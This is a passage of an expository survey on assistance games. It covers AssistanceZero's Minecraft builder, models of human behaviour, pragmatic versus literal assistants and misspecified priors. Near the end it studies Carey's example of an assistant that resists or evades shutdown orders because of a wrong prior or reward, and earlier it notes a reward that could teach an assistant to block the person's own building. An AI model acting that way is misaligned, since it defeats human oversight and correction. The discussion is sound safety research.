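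The Hanabi evidence suggests that an assistant can expect people to choose helpful actions and to assume that their partner does the same. It gives much less reason to expect elaborate signals like the finesse from people who haven't learned them. None of these experiments gave a person a hidden goal and measured which signals they used without instruction, so it is uncertain to what extent people would wait, or start with the tomato, for an assistant's benefit.

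## AssistanceZero, a building assistant trained with a fixed model of people

*AssistanceZero*, a paper by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues named after their training method, describes a 2025 experiment in the video game Minecraft. People were given a goal hidden from the assistant, which had to infer it from what they built. This game has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty. To handle so many, Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the person in advance and train only the assistant.

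### The building game

A person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each location holds one of ten types of block, counting air as a type. At every step, each player can place a block, break one, move or do nothing. Because players choose both a location and a type of block, there are over 20,000 possible actions, although only a small fraction are valid at any moment. The reward parameter θ is the complete design of the house, which only the person can see.

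The figure of $10^{400}$ counts possible designs, hardly any of which look like houses. The goals come from a collection of houses that people had built in Minecraft, with separate sets for training and testing. Because real houses have floors, walls and roofs, the assistant can infer much of a design from a few blocks. It needs to know little about the design for some tasks, such as digging out a foundation once the person has marked its outline, but much more to help with decorations.

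Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the edit distance, the smallest number of blocks that the players must place or break to turn the current structure into the goal. The reward for a step that leads from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta).$$

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but according to its text, a correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one earns −1. Without discounting, a game's rewards would add up to the total reduction in distance, regardless of who did the work. The assistant therefore helps by getting correct blocks in place sooner. With the discount used in training, γ = 0.95, a correct block is worth about half as much if it is placed 14 steps later.

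### Why ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that trains an assistant over many games by making the actions that led to more reward more likely. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the design, but it built none of the house when the design was hidden.

If a correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, placing a block raises the expected reward only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so early training teaches it most clearly that placing and breaking blocks loses points. It can avoid the loss by doing nothing, but then it never discovers when helping would increase the reward. The other signals are noisy because the shared reward includes the person's own successes and mistakes, and even a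 sensible guess about the design sometimes turns out wrong.

The best of 21 PPO variants built 7.2 per cent of the house, and the worst did enough damage to score −14.4 per cent. The best variant rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and gave it extra training in choosing the right type of block. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward no longer matches the assistance game and could teach an assistant to stop the person from building so that it can earn the points itself. Training the PPO network to also predict the design did not solve the problem.

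### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. Tree search requires knowing where each action leads. In chess the rules determine this, but in the building game the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a design that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to predict the person's actions and the reward. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads.

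| Head | What it predicts | How the search uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each assistant action | To decide which actions to try first |
| Value | The total future reward | To score the point where a simulation stops |
| Goal | A probability for each type of block at each location | To estimate rewards |
| Human action | A probability for each action the person might take | To simulate the person |

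Each simulation starts from the current history $h$ and chooses the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average result of the action in earlier simulations, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, π is the policy head's probability for it and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions that have a high probability under the policy head and that the search has seldom tried. The search then draws a human action from the human action head, computes the new state and repeats the process until it reaches a history it has not visited. The value head scores that history, and the search averages the result into the estimates for the steps that led there.

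If the goal head gives stone a probability of 0.8 at an empty location and air 0.2, the expected reward for placing stone there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The search evaluates the assistant's action using the belief before the person acts. Because the person's action is evidence about the design, the search evaluates it using the belief after the person acts.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms, averaged over $n$ steps of recorded play:

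$$\begin{aligned}L=\frac1n\sum_{t}\Big[&\lambda_1 D\big(\pi_t^{\text{search}}\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)+\lambda_2\big(V(h_t)-G_t\big)^2-\lambda_3\log p(\theta\mid h_t)\\&+\lambda_4 D\big(p(\theta\mid h_t)\,\|\,p_t^{\text{old}}(\theta)\big)-\lambda_5\log p(a^H_t\mid h_t)\Big].\end{aligned}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward that followed step $t$.

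| Term | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Moves the policy head towards the actions the search preferred |
| 2 | 0.01 | Moves the value head towards the reward that followed |
| 3 | 3 | Raises the probability that the goal head gives to the true design |
| 4 | Rises from 0 to 30 | Keeps the goal head close to its prediction at the time of play, so that it doesn't fit only the latest houses |
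| 5 | 1 | Raises the probability of the action the simulated person took |

The third term requires the true design, which is available because the simulator selects the house. Learned belief search similarly relied on recorded Hanabi hands.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants in 1,000 games with unseen houses and a simulated person who imitated human players. The simulated person built slowly, so the house was often unfinished when the game ended.

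| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person placed and broke about a fifth fewer blocks, and the pair finished more of the house. Search helped during training but added nothing during play, because the policy head had already learned from it. In a separate test, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2 per cent to −0.6 per cent without the network's memory.

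### Choosing a model of people

To model people, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five players. In half the games the player built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the design. They compared eight models. Two were trained by reinforcement learning without human data. Three learned to imitate the recorded actions from the solo games, the assisted games or both. The last three used piKL, which searches for rewarding actions while staying close to an imitation model. Earlier researchers had applied piKL to Hanabi.

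The table shows four of the models. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the actions of real people, so lower is better.

| Model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House built alone after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
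| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

If the cross-entropies use natural logarithms, the imitation model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15 per cent, while PPO gave it about 1 in 200,000. PPO's training included a bonus for randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann model of human choice used in earlier sections. Without other constraints, that model evidently describes Minecraft players badly.

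The imitation model predicted individual actions best but built much too slowly, probably because small errors led it into situations that the recordings didn't cover. piKL was slightly less accurate but built at nearly the same speed as people. Its main setting controls how closely the search follows the imitation model. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values. piKL built faster than people with one and more slowly with another, so they chose the value in between.

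They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL generally did best, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. This is better evidence for piKL than the match in speed, because an assistant has to work with people who differ from the model it trained with. But the imitation data came from only five people, four of whom already knew Minecraft.

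### The tests with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games with the design removed, and acted when it was confident, like an autocomplete program. The second started from the first and learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. They call this supervised fine-tuning, after the similar stage in training language models.

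When the piKL model played the person, it took 245 actions without an assistant, 240 with the first imitator, 241 with the second and 179 with AssistanceZero. The second imitator had only nine games of expert help to copy, though Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings for it. AssistanceZero had practised for about 8 million steps with the same piKL model used in the test. The result is therefore weak evidence against imitation in general. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, because people would have had to judge single actions such as a step to the left.

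In a later study, sixteen people each received a different unseen house, shown as a transparent blueprint, and built it once for practice. They then built it four more times in a varied order: alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The expert couldn't see the design either, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0, with margins of error of 0.3 to 0.5. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

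Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example on the *AssistanceZero* project page, the assistant has built the walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps remove the others.

This is direct evidence that an assistant trained with a simulated person can infer a real person's goal in a large task. But the study is small, and the blueprint gave people a complete, unchanging goal, which they often don't have outside an experiment.

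### What a fixed human policy removes

With 20,000 actions and $10^{400}$ designs, the number of prescriptions a coordinator could give the person has more than $10^{400}$ digits. The modified Bellman update of Malik and colleagues avoids searching through them, but it still computes a value for every goal. With a fixed human policy, the assistant's search only has to sample what the person might do.

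AssistanceZero's belief about θ consists of the goal head's 11,000 probabilities, ten for each location. Like BAD's belief about Hanabi cards, it is factorised. If the walls are equally likely to be four or five blocks high, and a fifth row would contain 20 blocks, the goal head should give each of those blocks a probability of 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole row about a one in a million chance of belonging to the design, when the true probability is 1/2.

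This error does less harm than in Hanabi. Rewards in the building game add up location by location, so the expected reward of placing a block depends only on the probabilities at that location. AssistanceZero also recomputes the whole belief from the history after each action, while BAD carried its factorised belief from turn to turn. If the person places one block in the fifth row, the network can raise the probability of the other 19 blocks at once. The correction to the walls probably works the same way.

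AssistanceZero doesn't choose the human's and assistant's policies jointly. Instead, the assistant learns a best response to a fixed model of the human. In the small building game with structures X and L, the best response to a literal human averages 0.7, while the best pair of policies scores 1.0. Nobody knows what the best pair would score in Minecraft.

*AssistanceZero* defines the human's policy as a function of the state and θ alone. To justify this part of the simplification, it cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the result that some optimal human policy has this form. Their corollary is weaker, because its human policy also depends on the assistant's belief.

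The stronger claim is false in general. Suppose a person wants tea, coffee, milk or water, with equal probability, and can press two unmarked buttons. The assistant makes a drink after two presses, and the presses leave no visible trace. If the person's policy can use the assistant's belief, the first press can narrow the choice to two drinks and the second can settle it, so the pair always succeeds. If the policy can use only the state and θ, the person must follow the same rule for both presses, because the situation is the same each time. The best such policy is to press left twice for tea, right twice for coffee and at random for milk. It always succeeds for tea and coffee, half the time for milk and never for water, for an average success rate of 62.5 per cent.

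The loss is probably smaller in Minecraft because the blocks stay on the grid, so the state records much of what has happened, including the assistant's visible mistakes. A person can correct a wall without knowing what the assistant believes about the roof. But a human policy that doesn't depend on the assistant's belief can't signal more clearly when the assistant is still unsure, or stop signalling once the assistant has understood.

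In practice, the human models in *AssistanceZero* use the history, because a network with memory predicted people better. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the memory from the imitation model, its cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13 for people building alone. A model with memory could in principle imitate people who adjust their signals. But the search inside piKL doesn't plan such signals, because it assumes that the assistant will do nothing. In this respect the simulated person is a literal human, and any teaching it does has to be imitated from the recorded games.

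*AssistanceZero* lists an understanding of pragmatic communication among the assistant's behaviours. The assistant doesn't need this understanding to respond to a correction, since a literal human would also remove a misplaced block.

The assistant's belief uses only the shared history, so in principle the person could compute it too. But a person can't run the network and doesn't know which human model it learned from, so only the belief's inputs are public. AssistanceZero doesn't need the belief itself to be public, because the simulated person never uses it and the two players have no convention to agree on. The assistant's performance depends instead on how closely real people resemble the human model.

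### Assistants that use language

A goal stated in ordinary language has no grid of locations to spread probabilities over. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle such goals. Their method, REVOIR, also uses a fixed model of the user, but it stores its belief about the goal as a short list of possible interpretations. A language model proposes the interpretations and weights each one by how well it fits the conversation.

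REVOIR then estimates whether a question is worth asking. In the kitchen example, a helper who gives the sandwich a probability of 0.73 can expect to score 0.73 by making one immediately. If it first asks a question that reveals what the user wants, it can expect to score 1 minus the penalty for asking, so it should ask if the penalty is below 0.27. If the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards, acting first may be better.

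On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated the users with language models that differed from the assistant's user model, so the test did not assume that the assistant had the right model. REVOIR looks only one question or correction ahead and is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

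In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) also drop the assumption that θ stays fixed. Someone shopping for a cake may ask for ingredients, then decide on vanilla, then rule out dairy. Their assistant adds, removes and ranks goals as the conversation continues, and they don't claim it is optimal either. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to increase what the user can achieve, without inferring a reward. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time.

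Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to train language models that is closer to their own method. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with much the same structure, but without an explicit belief or a tree search. They trained copies of a small language model, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to act as a person, and another was trained on what people wrote in real conversations with chatbots.

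In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51 per cent of comparisons with the untrained version, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on human data won 58 per cent. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant on a separate benchmark, but a larger simulator based on human data did. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) offers a likely reason. Developers train these models to be good assistants, so the models tend to be cooperative and well organised when they play users, which makes the assistant's task easier than it is with people.

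Testing only with the role-playing model would not have revealed the difference between the two assistants, which scored 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100 with that partner. With the simulator based on human data, the assistant trained by role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5.

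## When people do not follow the policy the assistant assumes

An assistant will often work with people who behave differently from those it was designed for. A pragmatic assistant expects people to teach it and a literal assistant doesn't, and either can be wrong about its user. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. Most earlier work on assistance games had favoured pragmatic assistants.

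### A ranking of four pairings

Let $U(H,A)$ be the average payoff when a human follows policy $H$ and an assistant follows policy $A$. The literal assistant $A_L$ is the best response to the literal human $H_L$. The pedagogic human $H_P$ does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal human does. The pragmatic assistant $A_P$ is the best response to the pedagogic human. Milli and Dragan prove that

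$$U(H_P,A_P)\;\ge\;U(H_P,A_L)\;\ge\;U(H_L,A_L)\;\ge\;U(H_L,A_P).$$

The proof has three steps, one for each inequality:

1. With a pedagogic human, no assistant does better than the pragmatic one, because it is the best response.
2. With a literal assistant, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human, by definition.
3. With a literal human, no assistant does better than the literal one, because it is the best response.

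The ranking holds in any game with a shared payoff, whether the payoff is reward or the accuracy of the assistant's guess about the goal. It doesn't require people to be rational, only that the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal one.

A literal assistant with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pragmatic assistant with a literal human, and Milli and Dragan conclude that literal interpretation is more robust. But this comparison changes both the person and the assistant, and a designer can choose only the assistant. For a given person, the ranking shows only that an assistant with the right model of that person does at least as well as one with the wrong model, not which wrong model reduces performance more.

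The building game with structures X and L illustrates the difference, though Milli and Dragan didn't study this game. As before, 30 per cent of people want X, and all of them put the first block at the side. A literal human who wants L puts it at the side half the time and on top half the time, while a pedagogic human who wants L always puts it on top.

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
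|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Pedagogic human | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The literal assistant's belief in X never gets above 0.46, so it always builds L and scores 0.7 whatever policy the human follows. The pragmatic assistant builds X after a block at the side and L after a block on top. With literal humans, it succeeds for everyone who wants X and half of those who want L, so it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65.

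The four values follow the ranking, but the two mistakes are far from equal. Treating a literal person as a teacher loses 0.05, and treating a teacher as a literal person loses 0.3. If a share $p$ of people are pedagogic and a share $b$ want X, with $b$ below 1/3, the pragmatic assistant does better when

$$p+(1-p)\,\frac{1+b}{2}\;>\;1-b,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\;>\;\frac{1-3b}{1-b}.$$

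At $b=0.3$, the pragmatic assistant does better than the literal one if more than 14 per cent of people are pedagogic. At $b=0.1$, the threshold rises to 78 per cent, because nine people in ten want L and the pragmatic assistant builds the wrong structure half the time for those who are literal. Once $b$ exceeds 1/3, the literal assistant also builds X after a block at the side, so the two assistants behave identically.

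An assistant that knew $p$ could allow for both kinds of people. After a block at the side, its belief in X would be

$$\frac{b}{b+(1-b)(1-p)/2},$$

which exceeds 1/2 exactly when $p$ is above the threshold. So in this game, the best it could do is act like whichever of the two assistants suits the population. The choice depends on how common teaching is and how common each goal is, and neither assistant is safer in general.

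### A test with recorded demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from the second experiment of Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group also earned the points of a learner who would watch their route and then cross a different grid. Ho and colleagues found no difference between the groups in points won on their own routes.

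Milli and Dragan gave the recorded routes to a literal and a pragmatic assistant. Both started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions and guessed the one they ended up finding most probable. The literal assistant assumed that people follow the Boltzmann rule. The pragmatic assistant assumed that they also earn a bonus for informing a literal assistant:

$$r'=r+\kappa\,\big[b_{t+1}(\theta)-b_t(\theta)\big].$$

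Here $b_t(\theta)$ is the literal assistant's belief in the true reward function at step $t$, and κ is how much the person cares about teaching. The parameter values came from a later paper by Ho and others, who chose them to match the demonstrations, so the pragmatic assistant's model was already tuned to these people.

With simulated teachers who followed this model, the pragmatic assistant guessed better than the literal one. With the real routes, the literal assistant did slightly better even for people who had been asked to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were.

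The literal assistant still benefited from teaching. Ho and colleagues had found the same with a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It takes every demonstration literally, but it learned the tile values better from people who were trying to show them.

Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching. The pedagogic model fitted 70 per cent of that group better than the literal model did, while the literal model fitted 90 per cent of the other group better. With about 30 people in each group, the 70 per cent could easily be off by 15 points. If 70 per cent of people taught in the building game, the pragmatic assistant would do better than the literal one at $b=0.3$, by 0.895 to 0.7, but the literal one would do better at $b=0.1$, by 0.9 to 0.865. People who haven't been asked to teach would probably teach less often.

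When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with 70 per cent teachers, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by ten points to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and literal behaviour from one action to the next. An even mixture fitted the group best, but individuals varied widely. The pragmatic assistant guessed correctly 97 per cent of the time when everyone used the even mixture, and 90 per cent when each simulated person used the mixture that fitted a real person.

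This explains only part of the result, because at 90 per cent the pragmatic assistant would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan did not identify. They recommend looking for assistants that are easier to teach instead of ones that assume more about their teachers.

The experiment is good evidence that a pragmatic assistant can fail even with a carefully fitted model. It is weaker evidence about assistance games, because the people finished their demonstrations before any assistant acted and so couldn't see a misunderstanding and correct it. They also believed they were teaching another person.

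### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' actions better than the literal model did, but it didn't help the assistant infer what they were teaching. The mixture model predicted their actions better still, yet giving it to the pragmatic assistant made no difference either.

A model's predictive score depends on every detail of what people do, but Bayes' rule uses only how an action's probability differs between goals. Suppose a model of the kitchen gives the person half the true probability of choosing bread, whatever recipe they want. Its predictions are poor, but the error cancels when the helper sees that choice and updates its belief. A model can also predict most actions very well and be wrong about the few that distinguish one recipe from another.

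Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that the better predictor can be worse at inference. They use abstract symbols, but kitchen actions make it easier to follow. Nine people each choose a first action:

| | Wait | Bread | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people who want a sandwich | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six people who want soup | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1's probabilities for soup | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
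| Model 2's probabilities for soup | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both models give the correct frequencies for the sandwich. Model 1 is also exactly right about soup, and it makes the nine observed actions four times as probable as Model 2 does. Waiting and tomatoes reveal the goal under either model, so only bread is ambiguous. Starting from even odds, a helper with Model 1 gives soup a probability of 1/2 after bread, and a helper with Model 2 gives it 2/3. Two of the three people who chose bread did want soup. Multiplying the probabilities that each helper gives to the true goals yields (1/2)³ = 0.125 for Model 1 and 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148 for Model 2. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but its data give 2.)

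The example works because the prior is wrong. Both helpers start from even odds although twice as many people want soup, and Model 2's mistake happens to compensate. If the helpers started with a probability of 2/3 for soup, Model 1 would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128. When the prior and the model of people are both exactly right, no other model can do better on average. Real models of people are never exactly right, so a designer can't assume that better prediction will always improve inference.

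Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate a designer's model of a person must be to infer that person's reward. They proved that, when actions are continuous, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's real policy and still lead to a badly wrong reward. The squared error in the reward parameters can exceed half the largest possible value. Their proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

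Their positive result assumes that, for both the model and the person, the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if changing a parameter makes an action less likely, changing it further in the same direction can't make the action more likely again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

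where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter, $\theta^*$ the true one, $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy $\pi^*$ and the model $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ measures how strong the concavity is.

Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people playing Lunar Lander, in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play therefore inferred the players' intended landing spots inaccurately. Its error shrank steadily as the researchers mixed more of the real behaviour into its model.

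This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan. Hong and colleagues moved the model straight towards the true policy, whereas Milli and Dragan compared different models that were all wrong. Hong and colleagues also trained a single imitator on all ten players and treated it as the true policy, which removes the differences between people that hurt the pragmatic assistant. Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They characterised exactly which errors in a behavioural model are harmless, and concluded that even very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

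### Cooking with people who don't teach

Malik and colleagues tested mismatched pairs in their kitchen game, using three ingredients and four recipes. They trained assistants on four models of people and paired each assistant with all four kinds of simulated person. The table shows how often each pair cooked the right meal. The simulated people who make mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule.

| Person | Pragmatic, expects no mistakes | Pragmatic, expects mistakes | Literal, expects no mistakes | Literal, expects mistakes | Average |
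|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Pedagogic, some mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Literal, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Literal, some mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

Malik and colleagues emphasise averages that include the literal assistants. These averages show how much the team loses when people don't teach, but they don't measure what goes wrong when a pragmatic assistant meets a literal person. In most rows, the assistant's model of the person made much less difference than the person's behaviour. A literal assistant that expected no mistakes did as well with pedagogic people as the pragmatic assistants. Literal assistants had their clearest advantage with literal people who made mistakes, where the assistant with the correct model succeeded 48 per cent of the time and the pragmatic assistants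 36 and 41 per cent. With literal people who made no mistakes, one pragmatic assistant appears to do better than the literal assistant with the correct model. That can only be chance or imperfect planning, because an exact best response can't do worse on average.

Malik and colleagues also simulated people who liked waiting for its own sake. Such a person could mislead an assistant that treats waiting as a sign that the person wants the sandwich. Pedagogic people still succeeded far more often.

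Their pilot study had 12 participants, ten of them with a technical background. Each cooked with a pragmatic and a literal assistant in games with two to five possible recipes. Each game lasted two steps, and the participant saw the assistant's choice before choosing. Across all games, the pragmatic assistant was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It did about as well as the literal one with up to four recipes and significantly better with five. Ten participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

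Malik and colleagues told the participants that one assistant was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not. This may have encouraged them to teach and may have affected their ratings. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. The study suggests that people can teach in a very short task when they know the assistant expects it, but it doesn't show how many would teach unprompted.

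### Whether pragmatic assistants give people more control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that accuracy isn't the only consideration. They argue that, however accurate the human model is, a pragmatic assistant responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. It is also less likely to be overconfident in a wrong guess.

The building game partly supports them. At $b=0.3$, nobody can get X from the literal assistant, while with the pragmatic one everyone has a first move that leads to the structure they want. But people may not use that move. If they are literal, the pragmatic assistant helps the 30 per cent who want X and fails the 35 per cent who want L but happen to start at the side. At $b=0.1$, it helps 10 per cent and fails 45 per cent.

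Control becomes more valuable if people play repeatedly. Someone who wanted L and got X from a pragmatic assistant can put the first block on top next time, and will then get L every time. Someone who wanted X and has a literal assistant can't learn anything useful, because no first move works. A pragmatic assistant could therefore do worse than a literal one at first and better later, as literal people learn to use the signals.

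However, their claim that this holds regardless of the model's accuracy is too strong. At a prior of 0.1, a pragmatic assistant that assumes $\beta^H=5$ learns more from a block at the side than the literal assistant, but it still builds L every time. The person gains control only if the designer assumes that people choose much more reliably than this.

Recent studies suggest that people adapt to AI partners, but not always in helpful ways. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) reversed the usual roles and had people interpret an assistant. Its 114 participants monitored four drones and clicked on readings that became critical. One assistant announced every problem in full. The other used a model of what the participant already knew, and might say only "battery low" to someone who had reason to expect trouble with a certain drone's battery.

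After an incomplete message, participants' first click was correct 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 29 per cent expected from the literal content alone. With this assistant, they caught 85.8 per cent of problems, compared with 78.5 per cent with the other. This assistant also chose which problems to mention and when, so short messages may not explain the whole difference. The participants knew that they and the assistant had received the same briefing, which gave them the kind of common knowledge that public belief methods assume. Das and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which people interpreted an ambiguous message less pragmatically if they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a person.

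*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* also compared models with human interpreters.

In that 2024 paper, participants watched someone look for a coloured gem and judged which gem the person wanted and how a robot should help. A pragmatic model matched their judgments best. This is evidence that people interpret others pragmatically, but not that they choose their own actions to teach.

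People may also stop trying to teach the assistant. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), people had to identify items from a partner's descriptions, and some partners were AI models that process images and text. Some people first asked the AI clarifying questions, then gave up when it seemed unable to answer usefully. The share of people who teach therefore probably depends on whether the assistant responds to teaching, so a designer cannot measure it once and treat it as fixed.

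### Wrong priors and missing goals

An assistant can have the wrong prior as well as the wrong model of behaviour. In the building game, the pragmatic assistant handles a wrong prior better than the literal one. Suppose the designer believes that 30 per cent of people want X, but 60 per cent do. The literal assistant still always builds L and scores 0.4. The pragmatic assistant scores 1.0 with pedagogic people and 0.8 with literal ones, because it lets the first block override the prior. The pragmatic assistant of Fisac and colleagues recovered from its mistaken belief about the salad for the same reason.

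The assistant can recover only if it gives the true goal a nonzero prior probability. If a goal has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and each action doubles its odds, it takes ten actions to become more likely than not. If each action multiplies the odds by 10, it takes three. If the prior is zero, as it was for the bread with tomato that the kitchen helper hadn't considered, the probability stays at zero no matter how many actions follow.

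Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined how this kind of error affects an assistant's willingness to be shut down. Supporters of assistance games had argued that an assistant has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that continuing would be bad. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. The person knows θ and recommends an action. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the assistant calculates 54 where the true value is −50.

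The faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it values that action at 2 or 54, both above 1. This loses 50 points in 5 per cent of games, so the average score is −1.05 even with perfect play in all the others. Letting the person order a shutdown before the harm occurs doesn't help. The order may lead the assistant to infer that θ is 1, but the assistant then expects 54 points from continuing.

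Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. Suppose the assistant has the correct reward function but gives θ = 1 a probability of zero. It expects 2 points from continuing and treats any shutdown order as a mistake. A small positive prior would prevent this. The assistant should stop once its belief in θ = 1 exceeds 1/26, or about 4 per cent. If people order a shutdown by mistake once in 200 times, and almost always order one when θ is 1, a single order multiplies the odds that θ = 1 by about 200. A prior of 1 in 5,000 is then sufficient.

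Even with a correct prior, the assistant's obedience depends on the human's policy. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an assistant in an assistance game handles shutdown requests properly. One is that people never request a shutdown when continuing would be better.

A designer could avoid a fixed list of goals by having the assistant propose its own. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches someone assemble two coloured blocks and generates plausible goals from scratch at every step. A goal it hasn't proposed still has zero probability, but the helper can propose it later and check it against what the person has done so far. If the helper commits too early to a wrong goal, it has to undo its work, which can carry a large penalty.

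Another option is for the assistant to check whether any listed goal explains the person's behaviour. Bayes' rule doesn't check this, because it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 even if every goal makes the action very unlikely. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such actions out of their analysis and expect that an assistant would typically lose confidence and do nothing. Carey discusses a similar proposal, in which the assistant follows orders for a trial period and keeps deferring to the person if its model predicted those orders badly. This catches some errors, but if the assistant can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action, it will predict the person's choices perfectly and then take the bad one.

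Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. In the example, forcing the assistant to obey shutdown orders raises the achievable average from below zero to 0.9. But if the faulty assistant can avoid the situation where the person could stop it, it does, and the average becomes negative again. Carey tried compensating the assistant for the reward it expects to lose by shutting down. This worked when avoiding the shutdown button slightly lowered the reward, but not when avoiding it slightly raised the reward.

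## When the assistant also has private information

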